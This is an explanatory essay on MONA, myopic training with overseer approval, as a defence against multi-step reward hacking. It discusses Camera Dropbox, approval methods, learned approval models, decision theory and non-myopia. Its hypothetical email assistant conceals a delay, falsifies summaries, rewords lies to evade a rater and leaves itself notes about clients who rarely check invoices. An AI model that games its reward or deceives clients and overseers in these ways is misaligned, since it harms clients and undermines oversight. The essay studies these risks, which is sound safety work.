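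MONA also doesn't automatically become safer as forecasts improve. The forecasts in Camera Dropbox were of the intended score, which rewards the first box and penalises the second. A rater who perfectly forecast the recorded score, which is 1 point for each box, would have given high approval to pushing a box in front of the camera, because that leads to almost 2 points instead of 1. By the proof about perfect approval, the myopic agent would then have learned the best behaviour under the recorded score, which is to block the camera. This is a small example of Ngo's worry that good enough forecasts bring the old incentives back. MONA prevents the hack only if the rater doesn't foresee it, or foresees it and objects.

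Farquhar and colleagues designed their environments to make multi-step hacking easy to see, so the results can't show how common it is. They also describe an experiment, left out of the main results, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce lasting collusion. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, but eventually settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

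### Six ways to obtain approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. To compare them, suppose the firm learns whether the client is happy next week only from a summary written by whoever is handling the correspondence. The assistant would report a happy client whatever happened, while the overseer would report the truth. The client still has an even chance of discovering the delay. The honest email scores 4.6 under every method, because the client really is happy next week.

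| How the overseer obtains the approval | Source of the forecast | Score for concealing the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the job themselves | The overseer | 3.0 |
| Imagines the agent finishing it | The overseer | 3.0 |
| Asks a better predictor | A prediction market or research team | 6.6 |
| Finishes the job in a simulation | The simulator and the overseer's choices | 3.0 on average |
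| Has the agent finish it in a simulation | The simulator and the agent's choices | 6.6 |
| Has the agent finish it in reality | None, because the result is known | 6.6 |

An overseer can judge the email by imagining that they take over the correspondence and asking whether the email would help them. If the client found out, the overseer would apologise and report this truthfully, so the assistant's false summary can't raise the score. The assistant can still mislead the overseer about how likely the client is to find out. This method is safe but restrictive, because the overseer can approve the first step of a plan only if they could complete the plan themselves.

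People can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the overseer will usually do better by predicting how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what the agent does. This overseer gives the action 3.0 in the table because they don't suspect that the summary will be false. If they did, and cared only about the recorded figure, they would give it 6.6. If they cared about the client, they would have another reason to reject the email.

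A prediction market, in which people bet on what will happen, may predict consequences that the overseer would miss. But traders who bet on the recorded figure can profit by predicting it correctly without explaining their bets. If some of them know that the assistant falsifies summaries, they will bet on a high figure, and the overseer will pass it on as approval without knowing why it is high. The market does worse here than methods further down the list because the overseer asked about the recorded figure. Betting on the client's real contentment instead would require somebody to find out how content the client was in order to settle the bets.

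If the overseer finishes the job in a simulation, the agent can't benefit from a trick that the overseer would never carry out. But the overseer may carry one out by accident. For example, the agent could leave a cheerful summary in the files, and a busy overseer might send it on without checking it. In an experiment on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues found that approval computed from simulated results brought the unwanted behaviour back.

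Having the agent finish the job in a simulation is close to ordinary reinforcement learning. The remaining advantage is that the agent gains nothing from exploiting parts of the real world that the simulation leaves out. For instance, the false summary wouldn't help if the simulation measured the client's contentment directly. Farquhar and colleagues rule out scores that come from a model finishing the work, which include the success rates developers use to grade steps in mathematics. RLHS shows raters simulated results so that a chatbot can't mislead them within one conversation, but it carries a similar risk over longer tasks.

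With the last method, the overseer waits for the real result and works out each action's approval as an ordinary training algorithm would. This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has none of MONA's benefits.

In the discussion of the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah thought it was probably safe to let the overseer of an agent using a computer see an action's immediate result, such as the page that opens after a click, and that this would prevent silly mistakes. He also expected occasional bad approval to do little harm in such tasks. If the overseer carelessly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step, so the agent wastes a click but still makes the booking.

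### Approval from rules and habits

All six methods estimate how useful an action will be. The list doesn't include raters who follow a rule or react out of habit, although Farquhar and colleagues mention that approval could come from a hand-written function or from AI raters that look for good reasoning in each step.

The next table compares three raters. The first forecasts as before. The second subtracts 3 points from any email that deceives the client. The third has learned to subtract 4 points for the phrase "proceeding as planned", because past emails containing it went badly, and ignores other wording. Each total includes the client's contentment this week.

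| Draft | Reward this week | Total with forecast | Total with rule | Total with habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the delay | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Conceals it with the usual phrase | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | −1 |
| Does the same and attaches a misleading progress report | 3 | 5.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Conceals it in new words | 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |

The assistant learns to attach a misleading progress report when the rater forecasts outcomes, and to conceal the delay in new words when the rater relies on habit. It learns to be honest only when the rater follows a rule against deception.

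The rule's penalty for deception has to be large enough to make honesty score higher than concealment. If the rater subtracted only 1 point, concealment would score 2 and honesty 1, so the assistant would still conceal the delay. Any penalty would be enough if the developers left out the client's contentment and trained on approval alone.

The assistant can also try to make a deceptive email look honest. It might write that the team "is making good progress", which could be true even though the work is late. The rater can catch this by comparing the email with the project schedule, without waiting for the client's reaction. But training will reinforce any misleading email that passes the check.

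The assistant also learns little about planning from a rule against deception. Suppose two honest emails admit the delay, but only one gives a realistic new delivery date. The date disappoints the client now but prevents an argument next week. Both emails satisfy the rule, so the one that leaves the client happier this week is rated higher, and the assistant learns to leave the date out. The rater could add a rule that every such email must include a new date, but whoever wrote it would have had to foresee the argument.

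Another rule would be to approve only what the rater understands. In the discussion of MONA, one commenter suggested that raters mark down a leap in an agent's reasoning that they can't follow, even if it is correct, and prefer several small steps to the same conclusion. A rater can apply this rule without predicting where the reasoning leads, though the agent will work more slowly.

The rater with a habit isn't swayed by the progress report, because the report doesn't change the phrase. But this rater judges only the wording, so they would penalise an email that used the phrase truthfully, and the assistant can avoid the penalty by rewording a lie. The assistant doesn't have to plan this, because training will reinforce any new wording that happens to score well.

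The rater's habit may also change as results come in. If the assistant deceives clients so well that they never complain, the rater's dislike of the phrase will gradually fade. Under MONA the assistant has no incentive to cause this, because a higher score next month doesn't reinforce this week's email. The dislike can still fade as a side effect, and the assistant will then learn from the more lenient scores.

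### Approval from a learned model

People can't score every action in a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to give the approval. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of moves. One estimated the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to hacking. Heath used the difference between the two probabilities as the approval.

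| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect forecasts | MONA with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Did the job as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The figures for ordinary training and perfect forecasts come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath confirmed what the data contain but didn't repeat the training, so these figures aren't an independent replication. The last column shows the best of Heath's own runs with a learned approval model.

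The agent trained with the learned approval model did not hack, but it usually failed to do anything useful. A round lasts up to 50 moves, so if each training step is one move, 1,536 steps amount to only about 30 full-length rounds. The hack requires blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes, which takes more skill than pushing in one. The agent managed the simpler task only 12 percent of the time, so it would rarely manage the hack even if its approval model encouraged it.

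Heath points out this problem and notes that longer training might produce either a competent agent or one that hacks. Most of the results also come from a single run of each configuration. The results show that developers can use a learned approval model with MONA, but not that doing so is safe.

MONA's main attraction is that it might prevent hacks that nobody can recognise. Even a successful long run would not test this, because Heath needed examples already identified as hacking to train the classifier that predicts hacking. A proper test would have to leave the hack out of the approval model's training data.

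### A decision theory inside the score

A rater who scores actions by expected value also has to decide which consequences to connect with an action. Decision theorists disagree about this. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) worked out when an agent adopts its overseer's answer.

In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if they expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, an action's value depends on what the action indicates. Taking only the closed box indicates that it probably contains the million, so this choice is worth $900,000 on average, while taking both is worth $101,000. Under causal decision theory, only the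 action's effects count. The choice can't change what is in the closed box, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more.

Suppose an AI agent faces this choice and an overseer scores it. If the overseer waits to see how much money the agent gets and bases the score on that, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does, because the agent has to work out which choice is the better way to get the money.

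If the overseer sees only the agent's choice, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent chooses. An overseer who follows evidential decision theory gives a higher score for taking one box. An agent that maximizes its score will therefore take one box, whether it follows evidential or causal decision theory, because its choice causes the score under both theories. Oesterheld proved these results for every pairing of the overseer's theory with the agent's.

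Such problems could become more common with AI, because software often exists in many copies that tend to make the same decision. Suppose ten copies of the assistant write to the same client about ten late projects, and the client has an independent 20 percent chance of discovering each concealed delay. A rater who follows causal decision theory takes the other nine emails as given and considers only what this one adds. A rater who follows evidential decision theory thinks that if this copy conceals its delay, the others probably do too, and if all ten do, the client has an 89 percent chance of discovering at least one. The two raters could therefore agree on all the facts and still give this email different scores.

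Oesterheld advises overseers to score each action before learning anything new about the world if they want their own decision theory to govern the agent's choices. MONA requires nearly the same thing to prevent reward hacking. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. Oesterheld's analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, so it doesn't show what an agent would learn over many rounds of training. Oesterheld also mentions that an overseer could reward actions "deontologically", whatever their consequences. Such an overseer would not need a decision theory to calculate the score.

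### Plans that nobody foresees

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that no rater can foresee, but it could still do better than people. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might work faster and at a larger scale than people can, or invent a new strategy and explain why it would work. A rater who understands the explanation can approve a plan they would never have thought of. But an explanation can also persuade a rater to approve a bad plan. The assistant could explain why the client needs a new delivery date, or why the client will never find out about the delay, and a rater who forecasts might find both explanations convincing. Farquhar and colleagues accept that letting agents explain their actions makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

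Designers can recover some performance by making each step longer. If a step covered a month of correspondence, the assistant could learn how one email affects the next without the rater's help. But the concealing email and the false summary would then belong to the same step, and MONA would no longer stop training from reinforcing them together. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For a very capable agent, that step might be very short.

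Another compromise is to count the real rewards for a few steps and use the overseer's forecast for everything after that. Looking further ahead generally makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. The one-step agent happens to choose a path that is better in the long run, while the two-step agent gives it up for a gain partway through. An agent with a short horizon could happen to choose a multi-step hack in the same way, so they can't prove that myopic training rules out such hacks.

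Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how much harm an undetected hack could do. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA except where developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

### Training one step at a time and thinking ahead

Ngo's comparison of two agents showed that an agent trained one step at a time still benefits from thinking ahead if its rater forecasts well. The agent might then use its planning ability to pursue aims that the rater doesn't share.

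Farquhar and colleagues describe how this could happen. The agent might pick up a goal that differs from its reward, realise that it will act again later, and choose an action now that commits its future self to that goal. For example, the assistant could leave itself a note about which clients rarely check their invoices. MONA gives it no reward for doing so, but the rater won't penalise it either if the note looks harmless.

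An agent can also help agents in other episodes while caring only about its own score. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One ends the episode and gives the agent 1 point. The other takes 1 point from the agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that follows causal decision theory presses the first button, because helping the previous agent doesn't raise its own score. But an agent that follows evidential decision theory may treat its choice as evidence of what the agent in the next episode will do. It then presses the second button, because if they all help, each gets 10 − 1 = 9 points.

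Developers may also select for long-run results without meaning to. *Non-myopia stories* imagines 100 AI stamp collectors whose training accounts for only ten days at a time. Every 50 days, the developers replace the 50 worst performers with copies of the 50 best. The training is myopic, but the replacement favours collectors that sacrifice stamps now to get more later. Krueger and colleagues found in experiments that adding this kind of selection on top of training sometimes made agents less myopic.

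A company could easily do the same with its email assistants. It might train ten of them with MONA, one email at a time, and after a year keep the one that lost the fewest clients. If one of the ten happened to deceive clients in a way they never noticed, the company would probably keep that one.
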